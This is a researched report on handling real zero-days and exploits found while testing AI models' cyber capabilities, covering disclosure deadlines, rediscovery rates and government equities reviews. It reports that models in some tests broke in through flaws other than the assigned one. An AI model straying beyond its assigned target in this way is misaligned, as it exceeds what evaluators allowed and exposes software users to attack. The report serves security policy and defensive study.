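# What happens to real zero-days and working exploits found while testing AI models

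## What a capability test can leave behind

A cyber capability test measures how well an AI model can find flaws in software and turn them into attacks. The evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test, may be an AI developer testing its own model, a government institute, or an outside group, many of which are at universities. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its owner did not allow, and an exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. If people rely on the tested program, a successful test leaves the evaluator with knowledge, and sometimes working code, that a thief could use to attack those people.

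Many tests avoid the problem by choosing targets that contain no new real-world flaws. Some plant flaws in small practice programs that nobody runs outside the exercise, so the answers are useless elsewhere. Others use n-days, flaws that are already public and usually patched but persist on systems whose owners have not updated them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) draws 898 tasks from old flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux operating system and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) covers 40 known flaws in Linux and Windows. Someone who stole the results of an n-day test could attack only out-of-date machines. Such attacks still do real harm, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute a large fraction of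 actual damage to n-days. But fixes usually exist already, and the evaluator usually has no one left to notify.

Carlini and colleagues moved to unknown flaws when they tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The model had nearly exhausted the existing tests, and with a published flaw they could not easily tell skill from memory, since the solution might have been in its training data. A zero-day removes that doubt because it is a flaw that even the software's maker does not yet know of. The result of the test is dangerous because no patch exists.

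A capability test can leave behind many zero-days. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search twelve Windows components for vulnerabilities, without hints about where to look. The models found 146 distinct zero-days. The study classified 82 of them as only crashing the machine, 43 as leaking information, and 21 as flaws that might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. It counted a flaw as a zero-day if its demonstration still crashed the September 2026 build of Windows, which was nine months newer than the build the models had searched. This is good evidence that no working fix had shipped, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft had already received a report of the flaw.

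Evaluators also find zero-days by accident. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems attack 15 real web applications with a fixed list of flaws to find. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found one that was not on the list, a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI generation workflows. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 90 of GPT-5.5's successful break-ins and 69 of Mythos Preview's used a flaw other than the one supplied. The software versions were old, so many of these other flaws may already have been public. On current software, models that did the same would find zero-days, so a test on known flaws is safe only if the target is old or the model keeps to its task.

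### From a suspicion to a working attack

The value of a stolen finding depends on where the flaw is and what protects it. A browser sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps an attacker who has taken over part of the browser from reading files or damaging the rest of the system (Chromium Blog, *A new approach to browser security*, 2008). The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory and devices for every program. Chromium Blog's *A safer playground for your Linux and Chrome OS renderers* (2012) calls it a "juicy target" for an attacker stuck inside a sandbox. Mitigations make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, for instance by randomising where code and data sit in memory.

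The table sets out what a test may leave, from the least dangerous output to the most.

| Output | What a thief gains | What work remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | A place to look | Establish that the flaw is real and that an attacker can reach it |
| Crashing input | A way to stop the program, which on some targets is an attack in itself | Find the cause and learn whether it gives any control |
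| Confirmed zero-day | Assurance that the flaw is real and has no patch | Build a dependable trigger, then an exploit |
| Proof of concept: a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real | A trigger that anyone can run, often with an explanation of the cause | Turn the trigger into control and get past the mitigations |
| Reliable exploit | Code that works against one program, on the first try | Escape any sandbox and reach a victim |
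| Full exploit chain: several exploits in sequence | A route from, say, a web page to the kernel | Deliver it and adapt it to the victim's software versions |

Capability tests leave behind far more suspected flaws than anything else. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had logged 37,966 "candidates" from a year of searching open-source software with its models. "Candidate" is its term for every distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94 per cent, to be real. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix, and it may not hold for the remaining candidates because the firms see the apparently severe ones first. Even so, someone who stole the whole list would waste little time on false leads.

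A crash can be very useful to an attacker or almost useless. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely and repeatedly, so it could do harm without further work. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, also caused a crash, but they thought it would be hard to turn into an exploit.

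Most of the work of developing an exploit comes after the crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) split exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty line of code to running code of the attacker's choice, and tested models on 41 patched flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only one got past the inner sandbox that walls off the engine's memory, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran code of the attacker's choice on 18 of the 41. A proof of concept comes before most of this work, since it indicates only that a bug is "reproducible or reachable", as *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts it.

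The gap narrows as the thief's own tools improve. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the experiment. The "work that remains" in the table therefore depends on the thief's model, and an evaluator who files a proof of concept as low-risk is guessing which models other people have. Some confirmed flaws are still hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found remotely reachable flaws in the Linux kernel but, after several thousand scans, could not exploit any of them through the kernel's layered defences.

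Evaluators sometimes switch mitigations off to see what a model can do without them, and an exploit from such a test may fail on a real machine. When Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with standard mitigations on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. An exploit may also be too unreliable to use. An attacker may get only one attempt, and Cheng and colleagues note that stability is therefore often critical in the exploits people buy and sell.

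The most powerful exploits rarely rely on a single flaw. Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* says that most Chrome exploits need at least two, one to run code inside a sandboxed process and another to get out. Kernel exploits often need more than one as well, because a single flaw often lets an attacker either read memory or write to it, and neither is much use alone when mitigations are on. In one case, Carlini and colleagues and the model combined a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and an exploit that raised the attacker's privileges, so that a visit to a web page gave the attacker write access to the kernel.

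A chain like this can involve several software makers. On a Windows computer running Chrome, it might use one flaw that only Google can fix and another that only Microsoft can fix. The first patch breaks the chain, but the unpatched flaw remains useful to anyone who can find a replacement for the patched one.

### The copies that nobody set out to make

Securing the exploit file may not be enough to secure the exploit, because the transcript of the run also contains the steps the model took to write it, including failed versions and the reasoning that led to the flaw. Kim and colleagues store the complete transcript, with every message and tool call, inside each bug report, next to the proof of concept and two scripts that build and run it. This is sensible practice for checking results, but anyone who steals a single folder gets the proof of concept, the explanation and the history of the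 search.

Grading spreads knowledge of the flaws further. To judge whether each report was valid, Kim and colleagues submitted its analysis of the flaw to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, even when a model from Anthropic or xAI had written the report. When an outside evaluator tests a model over the internet, everything the model reads and writes passes through the company that hosts it. Whether the company keeps a copy depends on its logging and on its agreement with the evaluator.

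Traces of a test can also remain on the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which most of these tests run. Kim and colleagues start every run from disposable copies, but an evaluator who saves the machine for later study also saves whatever the model left on its disk or in its memory. Lee and Brumley posted the transcripts of all the public models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. That is reasonable for a test on patched flaws, provided that no model also found an unpatched one.

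Training data may be the hardest copy to recover. If a developer trains a later model on transcripts from a test, that model might reproduce the flaw for a user who asks in the right way, even if the original files have been deleted. The evidence for this is indirect. Kim and colleagues worried about a parallel case, in which a model recalls a flaw from a public fix. They found that the dates made this possible for 27 of 248 findings, but could not tell from the dates alone whether it had happened.

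### The parties and their decisions

Security researchers had divided up the work of handling such findings long before AI models produced any. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, and its *CERT Guide to CVD* is a standard description of the process. CERT/CC distinguishes five roles: the finder, who discovers the flaw; the reporter, who notifies the maker; the vendor, who makes or maintains the product; the deployer, who must install the fix; and the coordinator, who helps the others work together.

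In AI testing, the evaluator is the finder and normally the reporter. The vendor may be a company with a security department or a few volunteers who maintain an open-source project. Deployers are simply the users here, and range from hospitals to people with a phone. The model's developer has no role of its own in the older scheme, although it may hold the transcripts. Governments can take almost any role. They run tests, coordinate disclosure and use the software, and their intelligence agencies may want the flaw for themselves. One organization can also hold several roles. Google makes both Chrome and AI models, Anthropic acts as developer and evaluator, and CERT/CC has played all five of its own roles at some point.

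After a find, the evaluator has to confirm that the flaw is real. Kim and colleagues replayed each report on four fresh pairs of virtual machines, and 58 of the 334 reports in their main comparison failed the check. Anthropic relies largely on outside firms for confirmation and describes human review as the step that limits the pace. By November 2026, the firms had not reviewed more than 31,000 of its candidates. Because confirmation can be slow, containment has to start at the first plausible crash. From then on, someone needs custody of the material, meaning control over who can read, copy, run, move or delete it. The storage also needs controls suitable for a working exploit if the test produces one.

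The evaluator must then identify the owners, which is harder when products share code. V8 is part of many products, including Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and the desktop versions of Slack and Discord. Google can fix the engine, but each of the other makers has to ship the fix to its own users.

Reporting a flaw to the software's maker usually starts the countdown to a disclosure deadline, after which the finder publishes under its own policy. The customary deadline is 90 days. Finders set deadlines partly because of rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw while the maker delays. As a rough measure of that chance, 16 of the 70 zero-days in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were found by more than one model. Each model had only one run per target, so longer searches would probably overlap more. If a maker does not answer, a coordinator can step in. Anthropic's *Coordinated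 vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* provides for this after 15 days of silence, for reports from January 2027 onwards.

Deciding what to publish and when remains difficult even after the maker has released a fix. During the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and a user installing it, an attacker can study the patch to locate the flaw. Under the same policy, full technical details are generally held back for 30 days after a patch. Evaluators who want to publish their tests face a similar choice. Liu and colleagues added zero-days to their public dataset only after reporting them to the developers. In some cases they waited for the fix and used the flaw as an n-day instead.

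The last decision is whether to keep the exploit or delete it. Keeping it lets the software's maker check that a fix works and lets the evaluator compare the next model with the last, as Anthropic did with the Firefox flaws. But the exploit is also worth stealing until users have installed the patch. A government that holds an exploit may also conduct an equities review to decide whether to disclose the flaw or keep it for intelligence, military or police use.

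## How researchers came to give software makers 90 days, to 2021

By custom, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, though no general rule requires this. The custom spread through the industry mainly through Google's example, as Stahie (2021) notes in *Google's Project Zero Changes the 90-Day Disclosure Policy*. It grew out of a longer dispute over whether finders should publish flaws at all.

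### Secrecy, full disclosure and 45 days

In the 1990s, a researcher who found a security flaw might tell the software maker privately and wait for a patch, with no deadline. Some makers took so long that frustrated researchers posted their findings on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure.

Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) summarizes both sides' arguments. Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers might already be using a flaw, so publishing it let users protect themselves immediately and pushed the maker to fix it quickly. Supporters of private reporting answered that publishing before a patch exists puts users at needless risk. Much of the disagreement depended on how often attackers already know about a flaw when a researcher reports it, and for years almost nobody had data on that.

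In October 2000, the coordination centre CERT/CC adopted a compromise. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. The centre thought 45 days was already hard for a large organization to meet and doubted that a shorter limit would help. It also rejected keeping flaws secret until a fix was ready, because in its experience researchers who saw no prospect of responsible publication felt forced to publish on their own. The 45-day limit was therefore partly a way to keep researchers from publishing immediately.

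The centre still would not publish exploits, as Government Technology reported at the time. A year later Microsoft argued much more forcefully for the same distinction. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), written after the Code Red and Nimda worms, accused the security community of supplying "blueprints for building these weapons". Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued that every recent worm had used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. That shows that worm writers used such instructions when they had them, but they might still have succeeded without them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, replying in his newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001), described Microsoft's campaign as an attempt to restrict the flow of information and one more round of "bug secrecy vs. full disclosure".

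Microsoft first called its preferred practice "responsible disclosure" and later "coordinated disclosure". Under it, finders waited to publish until a fix was ready, and makers had no deadline. Two international standards describe the maker's side. ISO/IEC 29147, on vulnerability disclosure, asks makers to provide a way to receive reports, acknowledge them, stay in touch with the finder and publish an advisory that tells users how to protect themselves. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal work of confirming the flaw, judging its severity, finding the cause, and developing, testing and releasing a fix. Both standards place their requirements on makers. The finder's role is to report privately, with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and to coordinate publication, but neither standard sets a universal number of days after which a finder may publish.

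A maker could therefore cooperate and still take years to fix a flaw. In 2010 Google complained that makers increasingly invoked "responsible" disclosure to put off fixes indefinitely, while attackers found the same flaws with the same tools. It proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. Its researchers could adjust the deadline to the difficulty of the fix, allowing more time for a design error than for a simple memory bug. In 2013 Google introduced a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Dark Reading's article on the change, *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors To Reveal Or Fix*, reported that Microsoft still held that patching means balancing quality against speed, and that no fixed deadline can do this.

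### Google's 90 days

In July 2014, Google created Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in any widely used software. Evans (2014), in *Announcing Project Zero*, presented it as a defence against criminals and states that exploit software bugs. The team gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Its members had lost patience with coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw private until the maker fixes it. According to Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had followed that practice for more than a decade, and many fixes had taken over six months while some flaws were never fixed.

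The first serious clash came in January 2015, when Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. Chris Betz of Microsoft said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" (Lemos, 2015, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*). Paul Ducklin of the antivirus company Sophos said Google did not meet its own standard, since Android fixes that it finished in days could take months or years to reach people's phones. His criticism exposed a gap in the policy, because the 90 days covered making a patch, but users are safe only once they have installed it.

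Google relaxed its policy a month later. It added a 14-day grace period for makers that had scheduled a patch, which would have prevented the January dispute, and stopped deadlines from falling on weekends and US public holidays. It also extended the 90-day rule from Project Zero to the rest of the company. Google (2015) called 90 days "middle-of-the-road", between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days of the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers. Yahoo already used 90 days. Google chose the deadline by judging what makers could manage, and offered no calculation of the risk to users at 60, 90 or 120 days.

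In 2020 Project Zero tried to address users' slowness to install fixes as well. Until then it had usually published details of a flaw when the fix came out. Under the new trial it waited the full 90 days even if a fix came out sooner, so a maker that patched early gave its users more time to update. Willis (2020) also hoped the trial would lead to better patches. Some makers had been "papering over the cracks", fixing the reported symptom but leaving the underlying error, so attackers could revive an exploit with small changes.

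The incentive did not get makers to fix flaws noticeably faster, Willis (2021) reported, and they still objected to publication before most users had updated. In April 2021 the team therefore set separate periods of up to 90 days for makers to produce a patch and then 30 days for users to install it, a policy known as "90+30". The table shows when Project Zero would publish technical details under each version of the policy, counting from the day of the report.

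| What the maker does | Policy in 2019 | "Full 90", 2020 | "90+30", 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 20 | About day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Releases a fix on day 85 | About day 85 | Day 90 | Day 115 |
| Releases a fix on day 100, with a grace period | Some time after the fix | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| Has no fix and no grace period | From day 90, at the researcher's discretion | Day 90 | Day 90 |

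The 2021 policy gave makers seven days to fix flaws already under attack, with a possible three-day extension, and gave users the same 30 days to install the fix. In every case, the maker and the team could agree to publish sooner.

Willis admitted that the extra 30 days would make defenders wait longer for technical details, which they use to decide which patches are urgent, check that a fix works, look for similar flaws and write rules that detect attacks. He presented 90+30 as a generous starting point and expected to move to 84+28 in 2022. That reduction never happened, and 90+30 remained in force until November 2026.

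### What a deadline buys and what it costs

A finder who promises to wait for the maker has no leverage, because the maker loses nothing by delaying. If the maker misses a fixed deadline, customers will learn that the flaw exists and that the maker has not repaired it. This threat works only if the finder carries it out, which is why Project Zero made so few exceptions. By July 2025 it had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design for which it allowed 216 days.

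Most makers meet the deadline. Project Zero counted 1,927 reports from February 2015, when the grace period was introduced, to July 2025. Makers fixed 1,629 of the reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch.

It is harder to establish how much the deadline itself contributed. In early 2015 Google reported that makers had fixed 85 per cent of the first 154 repaired flaws within 90 days, and 95 per cent of the 73 that it had both reported and seen fixed since October 2014. The second figure makes the policy look more effective than it was, because it leaves out flaws reported in October and still open in February. In the longer record, makers also fixed about 85 per cent of flaws within 90 days, and including the grace period raises the share to 97 per cent. The comparison with the years before 2014 is more persuasive,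 as is the case of one maker whose response time on the same product improved by 40 per cent over seven years. ZDI also told Lemos that nine years of its own data showed makers speeding up under deadlines. None of this evidence includes a comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline.

Some of the gain may also come from makers delaying fixes for flaws that others reported. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers moved its reports ahead of those without deadlines. Users may be worse off overall if a maker fixes a less serious flaw first because Google has set a date to publish it. The team responds that everyone should set deadlines, so that makers would have to rank flaws by danger again.

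The most obvious objection is that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that the short-term effect is roughly neutral. Its reports typically cover one link of an exploit chain, and an attacker who can build the rest could usually find a substitute for that link. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline, and publication makes defenders more alert. This argument is reasonable for a proof of concept in a well-defended program but much weaker for a finished attack. Project Zero concedes that criminals may quickly reuse a full chain.

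### How often two people find the same flaw

Project Zero's case for urgency depends on rediscovery, because delay would be harmless if only the finder and the maker ever knew of a flaw. Willis wrote in 2020 that the team regularly came across flaws that attackers had already found and exploited, but that is a biased sample from one team. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often flaws are rediscovered.

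In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that a private group had built or bought between 2002 and 2016, using records obtained by their employer, the research organization RAND. They searched for signs that someone else had since made the underlying flaws public, through a patch, a blog post or a mailing list. To calculate a rate, they imagined an owner who checks the stock at regular intervals and discards whatever has become public. The median loss was 5.76 per cent with yearly checks and 0.87 per cent with checks every 90 days. Without any discarding, about 40 per cent of the stock had become public over the 14 years.

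They also estimated how long an exploit stays secret, using 127 cases with suitable dates. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8. Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on a statistical model of how much longer those would stay secret. They expected a quarter of the exploits to become public within about a year and a half.

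Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the makers' own records instead. They collected 2,679 reports of flaws in four open-source projects, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted the flaws that at least two parties had reported.

| Software | Years | Reports | Reports with a duplicate | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
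| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from the corrected version of October 2017. In the first version, published that July, the authors had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's database, which also covered repeat reports by one person and copies filed by Google's automatic testing system. For the correction, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and filtered the Firefox records again, which lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. They also removed a thought experiment that applied their rates to the US government's secret stock of flaws.

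The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. Two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in that library, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one.

The yearly rates in the two studies differ by a factor of two to four, mostly because they measure different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw in private hands becomes public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often a second person reports a flaw before the maker fixes it. The private group was looking for flaws it could turn into dependable attacks, but many of those reported to Google and Mozilla would never have made a useful exploit. Search methods also matter, because automated testing, which feeds software junk input until it crashes, tends to find different flaws from those a specialist finds by reading code. Popular browsers also attract large numbers of researchers seeking the makers'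 rewards, many of whom use similar tools.

Both methods miss the most important rediscoveries, those by hostile groups that find the flaw and tell nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* criticizes the RAND study for this. The criticism also applies to *Taking Stock*, which relies on bug reports that criminals do not file. Herr and colleagues accept that their count is probably too low for this reason. Their observation period also ends when the software maker publishes a fix, because a second finder then has little reason to report the flaw.

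The RAND data are more relevant to an evaluator who has a working exploit, while the *Taking Stock* data are more relevant to one who has a long list of browser crashes. But RAND's 127 dated exploits, all from one anonymous group, are a weak basis for any general rate, and outside researchers cannot check them. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a representative of Exodus, a company that sells zero-days, said the average shelf life of a zero-day was closer to one year than to seven.

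### From a yearly rate to a 90-day risk

A simple formula converts such rates into the risk over a disclosure period. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at a constant rate λ per year. In a very short interval Δ, the chance of rediscovery is about λΔ, and the chance that the secret survives is 1 − λΔ. A period of T years contains T/Δ such intervals, so the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λΔ) multiplied by itself T/Δ times, which approaches exp(−λT) as the intervals shrink. The probability of at least one rediscovery is therefore

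P = 1 − exp(−λT)

RAND's rediscovery figure of about 5.7 per cent a year gives a rate of λ = −ln(1 − 0.057), or about 0.059. Ninety days are 0.247 of a year, so the chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw in that time is P = 1 − exp(−0.059 × 0.247), or about 1.4 per cent. The risk grows with the number of flaws held. At the same rate, and if flaws are rediscovered independently, the chance that someone rediscovers at least one of 100 flaws within 90 days is about 76 per cent.

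The 1.4 per cent figure is uncertain, even on RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart measured 0.87 per cent for 90-day intervals, but that is a median, which tends towards zero for short intervals because nothing happens in many of them. Their average exploit life of 6.9 years implies a higher 90-day risk of about 3.5 per cent, assuming a constant rate (λ = 1/6.9 per year). The two calculations use different subsets of the exploits, and a median and an average treat bad years differently. If the one-year shelf life from Exodus were right, the 90-day risk would be about 22 per cent, although a shelf life can end for reasons other than rediscovery.

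A constant rate fits the browser and phone data badly. Within a year, other people had reported 10.2 per cent of the Chrome flaws again. At a constant rate, 2.6 per cent would have been reported again in the first 90 days, but Herr and colleagues found 9.5 per cent by three months. For Android, a constant rate gives 5.9 per cent, but the actual figure was 20.2 per cent. Rediscovery comes early, probably because several people soon find the easy flaws, while the hard ones may stay hidden for years. Part of the pattern also comes from the records, which stop capturing duplicates once a patch is out. Either way, a yearly average can badly understate the risk while the maker is working on a fix.

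The formula also assumes that one person's discovery does not change the chance of another's, but in practice researchers watch each other. Herr and colleagues give the example of Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, who showed others that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look by publishing their findings in it. A new tool has a similar effect if many people start using it in the same month. The rate λ may also change from one period to the next, since it depends on how many people are searching and how well they search.

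Researchers who gave makers 90 days assumed that a fix takes months and that a flaw usually stays secret that long. Makers' experience before and after 2014 supported the first assumption. The 2017 studies broadly supported the second, since even for Android about four flaws in five had no recorded second finder after three months. The 90-day deadline made sense only if rediscovery was common enough to justify hurrying the maker but rare enough to justify not telling users for three months. Google allowed only seven days when attackers were already known to have the flaw. In November 2026 Project Zero announced shorter deadlines for all flaws because AI had made it more likely that several parties would find the same one, as Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure*.

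## Government claims on unpatched flaws before AI, 2010 to 2022

A disclosure deadline makes sense only if the finder wants the flaw fixed. Intelligence agencies often want it left open, since an unpatched flaw in a phone gives them a way to read the owner's messages. But their own citizens may carry the same phone, so some governments use an equities review to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The American version is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

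US officials wrote the first charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 and kept it secret, and for three years the agencies largely failed to follow it. In Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, recalled that only the National Security Agency (NSA) was reviewing the flaws it found, and only internally. In 2014 Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and supported its denial by revealing that a review process existed and leaned towards disclosure. A lawsuit made the 2010 charter public in 2016. The White House published a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*,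 in November 2017.

### How a flaw goes through the American review

Under the 2017 charter, an agency must submit any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. This applies whether the agency's staff or a contractor found the flaw, and whether or not anyone has written an exploit. Badly configured machines and products that simply lack security features do not count. The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends either disclosure or secrecy.

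| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw | The agency that found it | As soon as practicable |
| Notify the other agencies | The NSA, as secretariat | One business day |
| Claim an interest, and agree or object | Any participating agency | Five business days |
| Try to settle an objection | The agencies concerned and the secretariat | Seven business days |
| Decide | The Equities Review Board | Monthly meetings, or sooner if needed |
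| Tell the maker, if the board chooses disclosure | Normally the agency that found it | Seven business days where possible |
| Reconsider a flaw kept secret | The board | Every year |
| Reconsider a flaw that attackers have begun to use | The board | One business day |

The Equities Review Board has members from ten departments and agencies: State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command through Defense. The NSA also runs the secretariat, although it has more reason than most agencies to want flaws left unpatched. A White House official directs the process. In 2017 that was the Cybersecurity Coordinator, a post the Trump administration later eliminated, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*.

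Members weigh four kinds of interest. The defensive questions are the most detailed and cover how widely people use the product, what access an attacker needs, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the help it gives attackers. Members also ask how valuable the flaw is to intelligence agencies, the military and police, whether those agencies have another way to reach the same targets, and whether disclosure would expose an intelligence method. Finally, they consider the damage to relations with industry and with foreign governments if it became known that the United States had kept the flaw secret.

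The charter assigns no weights to these questions. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists and that even Microsoft struggles to judge the danger of its own flaws. The company may know its direct customers, but it can't easily trace its code into the medical devices and banking machines that other firms build with it, and government officials estimating the same risk know even less.

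If the board cannot agree, it votes. An agency with an interest in the flaw can contest the result, and the dispute goes up through the National Security Council. The board can also choose an option between secrecy and disclosure, such as warning selected organizations, limiting how agencies use the flaw, or informing the maker by "indirect means", a term Zetter notes the charter does not explain. Under the charter, an agency that reports a flaw should follow up with the maker and tell the secretariat if the maker is too slow.

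Under these time limits, about two months can pass before anyone tells the maker about a disputed flaw, even without an appeal. Notices and talks can take 13 business days, the wait for a board meeting can take up to a month, and another seven business days can follow. Project Zero's 90-day deadline, by comparison, starts only when the maker receives the report.

### Finds that never reach the board

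Two exceptions matter most to a government body that tests AI models. First, the board does not review flaws that come from security research or from responding to an attack, if the finder intends to disclose them rapidly. The second exception covers partner agreements and sensitive operations. If an agency bought a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, it reports the flaw only to the board's chair. The other members learn how many such flaws each agency holds. The full rules for this exception are in a classified annex.

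The research exception gets a flaw reported to the software's maker sooner, but the partner exception lets an agency keep flaws without a review, including some that badly need one. According to Zetter, a seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same zero-day to other customers. The government then has good reason to expect that someone else holds the flaw, but the review board never weighs that risk. In *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, Gaudion (2024) calls these exclusions "cavernous" and adds that agencies apply inconsistent tests when deciding what to submit.

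If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found a browser zero-day while testing a company's model, the flaw would meet the threshold because it would be new, secret and known to a federal agency. If the staff meant to tell the browser's maker at once, the research exception should take the flaw out of the process. However, the charter does not define "rapid" in days, so a centre that spent weeks confirming a long list of crashes might have to argue that the exception still applied.

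If the centre wanted to keep the flaw secret for a while, perhaps to see whether the next model also finds it, it could no longer rely on that exception. It would have to submit the flaw, so the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command would learn of it, and the intelligence agencies would have a chance to claim it.

If the centre's agreement with the model's developer makes all test results confidential, the centre may not be free to tell the browser's maker about the flaw, and it could argue that the partner exception applies. Outsiders cannot tell whether an ordinary testing contract falls under that exception, because the annex is secret. The maker might then learn of the flaw only if the developer reported it. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing before the test that either may report flaws to the makers of affected software.

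The VEP binds only US agencies. A private company that finds a zero-day while testing its own model does not have to submit it, show it to the NSA or wait for the board, and can report it directly to the software's maker. If the company tells an agency first, the charter applies to what the agency does next, because the flaw is new and secret. The company can still report the flaw in the meantime, unless a contract with the government prevents it.

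Even for agencies, the VEP is a policy that a president can change. Congress has written only the reporting duties into law, and Gaudion notes that no US law expressly forbids the government from keeping a flaw secret. Proposals to rework the process for flaws found by AI did not come until 2026.

### Britain's review and China's reporting duty

Britain published its own procedure, the Equities Process, in November 2018. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, runs it with its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies reviews each flaw first. If the experts can't agree, the case goes to an Equity Board that includes other departments, and then to the head of the NCSC. In rare cases it can reach the director of GCHQ and then the foreign secretary, as Bailiwick Express reported. Officials start by presuming that a flaw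 should be disclosed, and they review within twelve months any decision to keep one secret, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

The main difference from the American process is who makes the final decision. According to SecurityWeek, in Britain this is normally the head of a defensive organization, the NCSC, while in the United States the NSA holds the central administrative role. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, however, which weakens the contrast. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, made a similar complaint in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, saying that nearly everyone named as a decision-maker comes from the intelligence community.

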